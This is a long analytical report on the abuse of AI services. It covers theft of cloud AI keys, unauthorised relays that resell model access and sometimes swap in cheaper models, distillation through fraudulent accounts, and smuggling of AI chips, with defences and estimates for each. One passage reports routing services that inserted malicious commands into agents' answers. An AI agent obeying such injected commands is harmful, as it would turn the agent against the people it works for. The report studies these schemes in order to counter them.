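According to Sugue, Google's researchers advise companies to treat any unauthorised activation of a language-model service as a critical incident. This signal is much more specific, and at a company that has never used such services it should almost never be a false alarm. Test requests can also reveal a thief. Brucato published a rule that searches AWS logs for the error that the 2024 attackers' tests produced. Recording prompts also helps and may even deter theft, because the reseller software linked to that attack was designed to avoid any AWS key whose owner had logging switched on. However, the company then stores everything its own staff ask the models, some of which will be confidential.

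A hard spending cap limits the loss even if nobody reads an alert, but the provider has to build it and the customer has to set it, for the whole account or for each model. The cap does not detect the thief, who can still spend everything below it, and an intruder with administrative rights may be able to raise it. It also stops the service for honest users when unexpectedly high demand, or a thief, uses up the quota.

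*LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) recommends shorter lifetimes for credentials, which reduce the value of old leaks. If every AWS key expired after a day, a list of keys with a median age of five years would be worthless. The customer's engineers have to change programs that expect a permanent key, and the provider has to issue replacements reliably. Staff may also have to log in more often. But short lifetimes do little against a thief who acts within seconds, or against malware that stays on a laptop and copies each new token as it arrives.

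Once the owner knows of the theft, revoking the key should end it. Jet Night announced several outages to its customers, probably because victims had found the break-ins and revoked their keys. Revocation can fail if the intruder has already created other credentials. One attacker in Google's cases kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts inside the victim's cloud while watching the billing page to see how much the theft had cost. Revoking only the leaked key would not remove such an intruder. Revocation also stops every legitimate program that relied on the key until somebody replaces it, which is perhaps why owners put it off. Truffle Security could check 2,903 of the leaked keys for a newer replacement and found one in only 13.7% of cases.

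Seizing a seller's website targets the trade in stolen access rather than a single theft, but it requires a court order and a company willing to pay for the lawsuit. Microsoft obtained an order to take over a website central to Storm-2139 and says the seizure disrupted the group's services, though it is harder to know for how long. The ShadowRay attackers quickly rebuilt elsewhere after GitLab, a code-hosting company, banned their accounts in early November 2025. A court order protects bystanders better than a private company's ban, but it takes longer, and a seller who stocks only keys can move to another site in a day.

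### A stolen key over a weekend

A simple calculation shows why the time between theft and alert matters so much. Let r be the charges that the thief runs up per hour, t the hours until someone cuts off the access, and K the amount still available under a cap. The thief's bill is then

min(r × t, K)

and without a cap it is simply r × t.

Brucato gives a figure for r. In 2024 AWS let a customer use up to 500,000 tokens a minute of Anthropic's Claude 2 in each region, at an average of $0.016 per thousand tokens if input and output were equal. A thief who used the full quota in four regions would cost the owner $8 a minute in each, for a total of $1,920 an hour or $46,080 a day. This is the most the quotas allowed, and no victim is known to have paid exactly that, but it is well below what Google reported in 2026.

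Suppose a small company loses a key at 6 p.m. on a Friday, after spending $300 on its own usage that day. The company uses no models at weekends, and nobody looks at the account until 9 a.m. on Monday.

| Arrangement | What happens | Thief's charges |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, no alert | Theft runs for 63 hours | $120,960 |
| Alert at $1,000 of daily spending, revocation an hour later | Theft runs for about 82 minutes | $2,620 |
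| Same alert, but nobody reads it before Monday | Theft runs for 63 hours | $120,960 |
| Cap with $20,000 left for the month | Access stops early on Saturday | $20,000 |
| Cap of $1,000 a day | Thief uses $700 on Friday and $1,000 on each of the next three days | $3,700 |

An alert that someone reads promptly limits losses more than a daily spending cap does, but a small company may have nobody on duty on a Friday night. A monthly cap protects less than a daily one because it may let a thief spend the whole month's budget in one night.

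At $100,000 a day, a rate that some of Google's victims exceeded, the uncapped weekend would cost $262,500. With the daily cap, the bill would still be $3,700 if the provider counted charges immediately, because the thief would only reach the limit sooner. If it counted them an hour late, a thief spending at Brucato's slower rate could add up to $1,920 on each of the four days, which could triple the bill. On Monday the company would also find its own service blocked, because the thief would have used up the day's budget shortly after midnight.

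### Who should bear the loss

The customer is usually best placed to prevent a leak, because only the customer decides where to keep the key. The provider is often best placed to notice the theft, because it sees requests as they arrive, can compare them with the account's history and with other thefts, and controls the metering of usage. A rule that puts the whole loss on one of them gives the other less reason to act.

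If the customer always pays for stolen use, the provider earns revenue from it as it does from honest use. The provider still has reasons to detect theft, since victims may leave and thieves occupy chips that other customers want. But a default hard cap would reduce its sales, so on financial grounds alone it might prefer to leave the cap off. If the provider always refunds stolen use, the customer has less reason to guard the key, and a dishonest customer could sell access and then report it stolen. The provider would have to investigate every claim, and might respond by refusing small or unfamiliar customers.

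With a flat subscription, the provider already bears some of the loss, because a thief who uses a stolen session makes it do more computing for the same monthly fee. It therefore has a financial reason to look for signs of theft, such as one subscription in use in five countries. Use of a stolen API key instead increases the provider's revenue, at least until the customer disputes the bill. Providers probably watch subscriptions more closely than metered accounts, though there is too little public evidence to test this. The owner of a hijacked private server bears the whole loss and has to do all the monitoring.

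A sensible compromise is a low cap on every new account, with the customer liable up to the cap and the provider liable for anything beyond it. In the weekend example the company would owe $3,700, which is enough to make it careful with keys, and the provider would pay for any usage above the cap that its meter registered late. Customers who need more could raise the cap and accept the larger risk. This works less well for a big company that normally spends $100,000 a day, because any cap high enough for its business would also allow a very expensive theft. It would be reasonable to expect such a company to have somebody read the alerts at weekends, since it can afford to.

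## Resale of access through relays and false accounts

A relay operator can work without stolen keys by opening accounts under false or borrowed names, collecting free credits, splitting subscriptions, and selling the access to people whom the provider excludes or who want a lower price.

### What separates a relay from a lawful middleman

A relay looks much like several lawful services to the customer, but it differs from them in whose account the model's provider bills, whether the public can see where requests go, and whether the provider has agreed to the arrangement.

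| Service | Whose account pays the provider | Is the route public? | Has the provider agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised reseller, such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | The reseller's | Yes | Yes |
| Open routing service, such as OpenRouter | Usually the service's | Yes | Yes |
| Self-hosted gateway (software that the customer runs) | The customer's own | The customer sets it | Yes, in the customer's own contract |
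| Relay | The relay's | No | No |

Zhang and colleagues count only the last of these. They also list typical signs of a relay, such as missing legal documents and payment to an individual's Alipay or WeChat account. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 relays they found. But a relay that registered a company and published terms of service would still be selling access without the provider's consent.

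Eleven of the 17 relays run on One API or its offshoot New API, open-source programs that spread requests over a pool of keys. According to the commentary on Vectoral's findings, both are legitimate products. A company can use them to manage its own keys, so a relay's use of them doesn't prove wrongdoing.

The hardest distinction to make is between a relay and an ordinary app. According to *KeyPooling* (2026), a study of how relays handle cached prompts, OpenAI forbids resale but lets customers build products on its API for their own users. A homework app that calls GPT is therefore allowed, but an app that forwards whatever its users type and charges them by the token is very close to a relay.

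### Who supplies the accounts

Few people run the whole business. Qian describes merchants who register or buy accounts in bulk, and others who supply payment cards, internet connections and foreign phone numbers for receiving sign-up codes. Some engineers study the AI provider's software to learn how it checks accounts. The pool operator buys from these people, spreads customers' requests across the accounts and replaces any that the provider bans. A storefront, often run by the pool operator, collects payment in yuan. Its customers include individual developers, companies, app builders and smaller resellers who repackage the access on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site.

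Vectoral found a retail trade built on this, with affiliate programmes and directories of relays. One directory runs a daily lottery for API keys, and publishes the entries and the cryptographic method of the draw so that entrants can check it was fair.

These accounts agree, but neither rests on strong evidence. Qian relied partly on informal conversations, and Vectoral's main source was one thread on a Chinese forum. Okta's *free tokens for sale*, a longer report from Kirk's team, gives some direct evidence from two smaller English-language services. Poison Claude had left a status page open that showed 881 users, 872 of them active, and Ecomagent had fewer than 1,000 users. Okta thinks there are more Chinese-language services and that they are much larger.

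### How a relay can sell below cost

An account is worth obtaining if

d × v > k

where v is the list price of everything the relay can draw from the account before it runs out or the provider closes it, d is the fraction of list price that the relay's customers pay, and k is what the account costs the relay.

Poison Claude charges 5 to 15% of the official price, and openly attributes this to the $100 bonus credit that Amazon's cloud business gives new accounts. Reselling one account's credit at those rates brings in $5 to $15, which may still be more than it costs to create the account with a program that fills in sign-up forms. Okta counted over 105,000 automated attempts to sign up for one AI video service from 251 internet addresses, but gives the period as a month in one report and three years in the other.

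Credits for start-ups are worth far more. Anthropic offers new companies $25,000 to $100,000, and Google offers up to $350,000. At Poison Claude's rates, a $25,000 credit would resell for $1,250 to $3,750, enough to pay somebody to complete an application. Ecomagent claims to use such credits. Sample output on its website carried a marker of Google's cloud platform, but Okta didn't find that marker when it tested the service.

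A relay can also profit by splitting a subscription among customers. If it charges 10% of list price, it would have to sell more than $2,000 worth of use at list price from a $200 monthly plan, so it needs customers who keep the plan in use most of the time. Other operators resell unused quota or use student and corporate discounts. Some pay with stolen cards, or reverse the payment after using the service, which brings their cost close to zero. Qian could not establish how much of the supply comes from card fraud.

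Some access never involves a paid plan. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 513 open-source projects that turn free chat websites and coding tools into APIs. One project turns the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-support chatbot into a programming assistant. The projects contain 1,588 routes to a model, and 304 of these can switch between several accounts to combine their free allowances. Of the projects, 93% date from 2026. Many of them, however, may serve only the person who installed them.

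Besides substituting a cheaper model, a relay can charge for extra tokens. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, sent identical requests to relays and to the official APIs, and five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 extra input tokens. They could check the account balance at one of the five, and the customer had paid for the surplus. The relay may have added hidden instructions to each request or misreported the count, and the customer can't tell which. Suppose a request has 1,000 input tokens and the relay charges a tenth of the official price per token. The customer would pay 52% of the official price for the input if the relay added 4,200 tokens, and about six times the official price if it added 60,000.

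Finally, the relay may sell its customers' conversations. Every prompt and answer passes through its server in readable form, and records of a model working through real programming tasks would be good training data. Qian reports that, according to several Chinese developers, relays offer cheap access only to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs. But she says nobody has verified systematic sales. Datasets of Claude's reasoning with no stated origin circulate on Hugging Face, though they could have come from anyone with an account.

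Qian argues that a relay can charge as little as 5 or 10% of list price only if it also makes money from its logs. This seems too strong, because Poison Claude explains its prices by free credits alone, and a relay that uses stolen cards could charge even less. A very low price is poor evidence that a relay sells its logs.

### The audit of three relays

In papers accepted at two machine-learning and language conferences in 2024, Zhang and colleagues identified 92 projects that called a language model through an API. Of these, 21 (about 23%) used at least one relay. The researchers then searched GitHub for the relays' addresses, found more papers and relays, and repeated the search until they found no new ones, ending with 17 relays in 187 papers. The 23% comes from a small sample, but it is a better guide to how common relays were in research than the later results, because the later searches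 looked only for projects that used one.

Between September and December 2025, the researchers audited three popular relays in depth. Qian's article wrongly says they audited all 17. They tested eight models at each relay, or 24 endpoints in total, using a fingerprinting program called LLMmap. The program sends a fixed set of questions, measures how far the answers are from those of known models, and identifies the closest one. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest model was not the one advertised. At three more, it was the advertised model, but the answers were unusually far from the official ones.

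| Model advertised | Closest match | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open Chinese model | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open Chinese model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B, a small open Google model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which does less reasoning | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier version of the same model | 1 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash, its successor | 2 |
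| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o, its larger sibling | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, its larger sibling | 1 |

Seven of the mismatches look like downgrades. In the other four, the customer apparently got a newer or larger model than the one advertised, so the 45.83% failure rate does not measure how often relays swindled customers. Customers in those cases did not necessarily get a good deal, though, because one relay charged about seven times the official price for Gemini-2.0-flash.

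Chance is unlikely to explain so many failures. The researchers also tested LLMmap on six endpoints of their own, where they knew which model was running. It wrongly flagged an honest endpoint 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time. If all 24 relay endpoints had been honest, the 3% error rate would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

The program is less reliable at naming the substitute. At two relays, it identified the model sold as GPT-5 as GLM-4-9B, yet accuracy on a hard mathematics competition fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points. A model that small should have done much worse. Perhaps the relays used a stronger model that was missing from the database, or sent only some requests to a weak one.

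The fingerprint matched Gemini-2.5-flash at all three relays, even though the model's medical score fell from 83.82% on the official API to about 37% on the relays. Qian cites the fall as evidence of model swapping, which the fingerprint match doesn't support. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the relays may have run the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced to save money. The three relays also agreed with the official answers at nearly the same rate, between 49.57% and 49.65%, so they may all have bought from the same wholesaler, though Zhang and colleagues say that performance alone can't establish the cause.

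A fingerprint therefore shows that, on the day of the test, an endpoint's answers resembled one known model more than the others in the database. It does not prove which model produced them or that the operator meant to deceive anyone, and a match does not guarantee the quality of the official API. Using a relay for safety research can also make a model look safer than it is. On one test of whether a model can be tricked into giving harmful answers, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through the official API and about 0.67 through the relays.

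Newer tests confirm the problem but also show that a careful operator is hard to catch. Wu and colleagues asked 20 services questions near the limit of what GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 know, and compared their accuracy with that of the official APIs. They flagged seven of the ten services that charged less than the official price, and two of the ten that charged the same or more. A difference this large could arise by chance about 7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between price and quality, but their sample of three relays was too small to rule one out. The 20 services were also a different group. They had English websites and took payment by card or PayPal, and some may be lawful middlemen.

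Substitution is hardest to detect when a service does it only some of the time. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, the test flagged 4% of trials when a quarter of Astra's answers were replaced with those of Luna, a related model, 78% when half were replaced, and 100% when all were. When the researchers retested 35 combinations of service and model 11 to 18 days later, five were no longer flagged and two were newly flagged. One newly flagged service sometimes said that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded and sometimes answered the same question correctly, probably because it had begun sending part of its traffic to an older model.

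A relay can do more harm than cheating on quality if the customer's software acts on its answers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study of 428 routing services in which nine inserted malicious commands into answers and 18 misused credentials that passed through them. Wu and colleagues confirmed no such insertion in 3,332 answers, but they sent simple requests that contained no secrets to steal.

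### Distillation and the twenty thousand accounts

Training a model by distillation takes a very large number of answers, and a lab that can't buy them openly may buy them through a relay. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese labs of doing this with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three.

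Anthropic says that one proxy network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. It does not say how many of the accounts mainly served ordinary customers, so the number is better evidence of the relay's size than of the distillation campaign's.

Some of Anthropic's evidence is specific. Anthropic says that data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. But Anthropic did not publish the underlying data, and it competes with the labs it accused. In the same post, it also uses the episode to argue for export controls, which it has long supported.

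OpenAI and Google reported distillation in the same month, according to Lawfare, an American site on law and national security. In April, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported a White House memo that made a similar accusation against mostly China-based actors. In September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory says distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and that the Chinese government probably knows about it. It also says the companies used relays, cloud companies and premium subscriptions shared by teams of developers.

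The advisory's dates are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of them was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, while R1 had come out early that year. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for a later update of V3, but then the stated period is wrong.

The dispute over distillation is about access, since Anthropic and the American agencies accept that the technique can be legitimate. Chinese officials gave the usual defence, that distillation is standard practice, in talks in July, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report. A lab breaks no rule by distilling its own model, but if it uses false accounts to distil someone else's, it breaches a contract and may commit fraud. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's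 models*, points out that American developers also build products on Chinese models, which is a fair reply to the idea that only one side borrows. However, those Chinese models are openly released, so developers can use them without false accounts.

Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese ones. This evidence doesn't depend on the accusers' claims, and makes it hard to deny that the practice, known as distillation, is common. It is less clear how much distillation has helped narrow the gap between the two countries' models. An American official told Reuters it was the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

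Qian argues that Washington and Anthropic both misread the relay trade, because the labs are only a handful of customers in a market that mostly serves students, professors, hobbyists and programmers. She is probably right about the number of customers, although nobody has published a count. Labs could still account for most of the requests, since one lab can send millions.

### How providers find relays

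Accounts that share a payment card, an internet address or a daily pattern of use probably have one operator. Anthropic found shared payment methods and synchronised traffic among the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek. Linking accounts this way works less well against a relay that buys from many merchants, each with its own cards and connections. It can also flag a university laboratory or a company whose staff share an address and a corporate card. Okta warns that blocking household connections is risky because relays can route traffic through the same connections that honest customers use.

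Usage patterns can reveal abuse that account data hides. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. One such prompt is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data. Looking for such repetition finds distillers more easily than relays, because a relay's ordinary customers ask for the same things as everyone else. The advisory's other signals may be more useful for finding relays. They include new accounts that immediately use their maximum and subscriptions used far more than one person normally would, although a legitimate customer, such as a programmer working to a deadline, could trigger both.

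Companies can also share information, since a network that one provider bans may continue at another or through a cloud company. Anthropic says that industry partners who saw the same activity helped to confirm some of its attributions. But one company's mistake could cut off an honest customer from several services at once. Sharing also works only if the recipient acts. Okta reported Poison Claude to Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and hides their location. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of one of the relay's sites but declined to act against another.

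The advisory also recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, to make them less useful for training. This is a bad idea where relays are involved. If a relay mixes a lab's requests with those of students and programmers, the provider can't spoil the lab's answers without also spoiling some of theirs, and they would not know. Researchers who used the relay could then publish errors that the provider had introduced on purpose.

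### Would identity checks stop resale?

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Banks and companies that rent out machines face similar questions about who their customers are. The argument for these checks is that a relay needs many accounts, and one person can't verify them all with the same face. The conclusion that the checks will stop resale depends on five premises.

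1. *Every account that a relay uses must pass the check.* At present this is false. Anthropic applies its check selectively, and Poison Claude reached Claude through accounts at Amazon. Relays also use support chatbots and free websites that ask for no identity at all. Vectoral expects identity checks to push the abuse towards such applications. All the large providers and their cloud partners could adopt the same check, but a restaurant chain will not ask for a passport before it answers a question about burritos.

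2. *The person who passes the check controls the account.* Qian describes agents who recruit people in poorer countries to complete the verification and then hand over the account. Her precedent is Worldcoin, a project that registers people by scanning their irises, where merchants sold scans from Cambodia and Kenya for under $30. She also says that AI-generated documents and faces can pass some checks. Repeating the selfie at intervals would make a borrowed identity more expensive, because the agent would have to keep finding the same person.

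3. *A relay can't easily replace the accounts and identities it loses.* The division of labour makes this doubtful. If the provider bans a pool of accounts, the merchants who supplied it are still in business and so are the customers, and Qian says that a new relay can start within hours. This objection concerns speed, though, and says little about cost. Replacing 20,000 accounts at $30 each would cost $600,000.

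4. *The provider can tell which verified accounts serve a relay.* An identity check doesn't show what happens after sign-up. The accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged only about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Mixing customers' requests makes each account look even more ordinary. The provider would still need the evidence from payments and behaviour.

5. *The check costs honest users little.* Some honest people have no valid document, and others have good reason not to give a foreign company a copy of their passport and face. A leak would harm them far more than the loss of a password, since they can't change their faces. It is unclear how many customers give up when they meet such a check. A provider that applied it only to suspicious accounts would spare most people, but it would have to give up the first premise.

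The argument therefore fails as stated, but the weaker claim that identity checks make relays more expensive still holds. The inequality d × v > k gives a rough estimate of the increase. If a borrowed identity costs $30 and gives access to $100 of free credit, the relay has to charge more than 30% of list price to make a profit, compared with Poison Claude's 5 to 15%. Many customers would still consider that a bargain. If the identity gives access to a $25,000 start-up credit instead, its $30 cost hardly affects the price the relay has to charge. The real cost per account could also be lower, because a merchant can use the same person's identity at several providers.

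Reducing v would help more. If the provider gave out only $20 of credit at first, or usually closed a relay's accounts after $20 of use, a relay that paid $30 for an identity would lose money even if it resold access at the full official price. A modest identity check may therefore be enough if the provider also finds relays quickly, but even a strict check will do little if a false account survives for months.

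## Diversion of banned AI chips, and how large the trade is

Diversion is the transfer of controlled chips from a declared lawful buyer to a forbidden one. The chips usually leave the manufacturer with a genuine order and a permitted destination, and the paperwork leaves out only the last part of the journey. Because a single order may contain thousands of chips, a smuggler can manage with one false customer, while a relay needs thousands of false accounts to do a lot of business.

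### American chip controls from 2022 to December 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It widened the rules in October 2023 and stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025. Later that year it allowed sales of both the H20 and the stronger H200, but China has obstructed imports of both. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect in November 2026, limits Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips. It also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk of diversion, but exempts companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent if they meet reporting requirements. The same rule formally rescinds the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government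 never enforced. Another rule would extend the controls on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, but the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027.

### Three prosecutions

In November 2025 federal prosecutors charged four people with using Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that sold no real estate, as a front to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The prosecutors alleged that 400 A100s reached China and that agents stopped two later shipments of newer chips. Epoch AI still listed the case as an allegation in April 2026.

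In December 2025, the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, which targeted a smuggling network that exported or tried to export H100 and H200 chips worth over $160 million. The Texas businessman who ordered 2,400 chips from Lenovo was part of the network. He and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty, so at least part of the case is no longer an allegation. At the roughly $23,000 he paid per chip, $160 million would buy almost 7,000 chips. Epoch AI counts only 1,776, the number believed to have reached China based on the plea deal, because it excludes shipments known to have failed. The dollar totals in press releases can therefore be a poor guide to how much compute China gained.

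The Supermicro case is far larger. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, and an outside contractor. The prosecutors allege that the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers. According to the indictment, the company could not have stored or used so many machines, and a network of brokers took most of them on to China.

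The buyer still had to satisfy inspectors that the servers were where the paperwork said they were. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports the allegation that the conspirators showed inspectors "dummy" servers, replicas of machines that had already gone to China. Replicas would pass a simple count, so a completed inspection is weaker evidence than it seems unless the inspector checks that the machines work and are the ones on the invoice.

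Prosecutors give specifics for only part of the $2.5 billion, alleging that servers worth $510 million reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion into about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The same conversion gives about 29,000 if only the $510 million worth arrived. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the servers reached China, which fits the allegation that brokers diverted most of them.

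Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to the news site Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026), and prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself. On 8 December 2026 they added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen, to the case, accusing him of using his own companies to hide who was really ordering the servers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Liaw is awaiting trial, while Chang and Shao are fugitives. The new indictment connects the Supermicro case to a company that journalists and investigators had been watching for some time.

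### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore and was once one of Nvidia's largest customers in the region. According to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes, it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, containing at least 136,000 GPUs. Nvidia catalogued the machines at Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs, about 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported. Epoch AI assumes most of those 50,000 are B200s, which would give them the computing power of about 111,000 H100s.

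The gap doesn't show where the chips went. If Nvidia made its count before November 2025, part of the difference could be machines that arrived later. Other machines may have been in storage or at a site Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI allows for such explanations by starting its estimated range for the number of chips Megaspeed diverted at zero. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) notes that Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and said that it complies with American and local law.

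A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gives the American government's own timeline. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That same month, American agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

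On 23 November 2026, seventeen months after the inspection, Commerce added Megaspeed and six suspected affiliates in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its Entity List. American firms need a licence to sell to anyone on the list, and the government usually refuses one (Stanciuc 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). Commerce based the decision on a "significant risk" of diversion, a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

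Officials disagree about why it took so long. The New York Times reported that the Commerce inquiry stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*). A week later the two departments issued their joint statement, partly to correct what they called inaccurate reporting, and described a handover to the Justice Department instead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four departments had wanted Megaspeed listed for months but that "commerce has the pen". Investigators sometimes have reason to delay a public listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but that reason would have been weak here because they had already visited the company and questioned its chief executive.

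During those seventeen months the main known barrier was Nvidia's refusal to sell, and some chips seem to have got through anyway. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cut-off (reported in Stanciuc 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). At Megaspeed's average cost per GPU, that would be about 23,000 chips, or fewer if they were newer and more expensive models. Nvidia usually sells chips to server makers, which sell the finished machines to companies like Megaspeed, so its refusal works only if the server makers also refuse the customer. Machines already on order may also arrive after Nvidia's decision.

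*DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the indictment of 8 December appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to alleged smuggling. Prosecutors allege that Shao financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranged their shipment to China. They also allege that some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military. Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants.

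### Huang's testimony

In a prepared statement to two House committees on 1 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that as far as he knew Megaspeed had not diverted chips. By the end of an interview lasting more than eleven hours, he had accepted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China through diversion, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of the committees (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*). Two days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled." He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

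Huang testified that Megaspeed had been unwilling to let Nvidia's compliance staff inspect some boxes during a site visit, which led Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, to block further sales. Forlini (2026), in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*, adds that the boxes may have contained servers with Nvidia chips. The refusal was a reasonable ground for Nvidia to stop selling to Megaspeed, but it is poor evidence of smuggling, because boxes still on the premises had not gone to China. They could, however, have contained dummies or been waiting to leave.

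Huang and Teter disagree about when Huang learned of the block. Huang told the House committees that he learned of it "quite a bit later". Teter told them the following day that he had informed Huang "right away" and that Huang had accepted the decision, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026), which describes the transcript. Accounts also differ on when the block happened. Nvidia and the government date it to June 2025, Huang to July, and Bot Mutiny's account of Teter's interview to October. An October date would help explain some of the later imports, but it contradicts Nvidia's statement.

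Lawmakers also questioned Huang about a personal relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), whom some American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. He said that he did not believe she was an intelligence asset and that the relationship had continued after Nvidia blocked her company. Prosecutors have not accused him or Nvidia of taking part in the alleged scheme.

Nvidia's main defence is that Washington never formally warned it. The Commerce Department can tell a supplier, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence to ship to a particular customer. Nvidia says that when it stopped selling to Megaspeed, the company was neither the subject of such a letter nor on the Entity List. But investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records a month earlier, which would have alerted most companies. Huang also told senators that diversion was hard to control because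 it was probably done by a "customer's customer's customer". This fits the Supermicro allegations, in which the servers passed from a manufacturer to a front company and then to brokers. It is less convincing for Megaspeed, a large customer whose sites Nvidia had inspected.

### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI's April 2026 study adds up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports and gets a total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for 252,000 of these (89%), and the other ten account for about 30,000. Any estimate based on this list therefore depends heavily on two cases that no court has yet decided.

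The December indictment makes the sum less certain. Epoch AI added the two cases together because the front company in the Supermicro indictment and Megaspeed appeared to be different companies with different suppliers. They may well be, but prosecutors now say that Shao bought servers for Megaspeed within the same conspiracy. The list counts any of those servers twice if they also appear in the import records behind Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs, but not if they went straight from the front company to China.

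Some of the allegations may be false or exaggerated, and other smuggling never comes to light. Epoch AI corrects for both. In simplified form, its estimate is

S = a × R ÷ d

where S is the total smuggled, R the total alleged, a the share of R that really reached China, and d the detection rate, meaning the share of all smuggled compute that has become public. Epoch AI draws uncertain quantities like these at random many times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, and looks at the spread of the results.

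Epoch AI's median for d is about 25%. It drew on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects chip smuggling to be detected more often than some other illicit trades because authorities who catch a smuggler can trace earlier shipments. The main text gives a 90% interval of 10 to 80%, but a note gives 10 to 60%.

This side of the model gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Multiplying 530,000 by the 25% detection rate gives about 132,000, so the model in effect counts a little less than half of the alleged 282,000, though this is approximate because the medians of uncertain quantities don't multiply exactly. The table holds the 132,000 fixed and varies only the detection rate, then repeats the calculation with all 282,000 counted. The percentages are shares of China's total compute, assuming it had about 1.2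 million H100-equivalents from lawful imports and its own factories.

| Detection rate | If 132,000 of the alleged total reached China | If all 282,000 did |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million (52%) | 2.8 million (70%) |
| 25% | 530,000 (31%) | 1.1 million (48%) |
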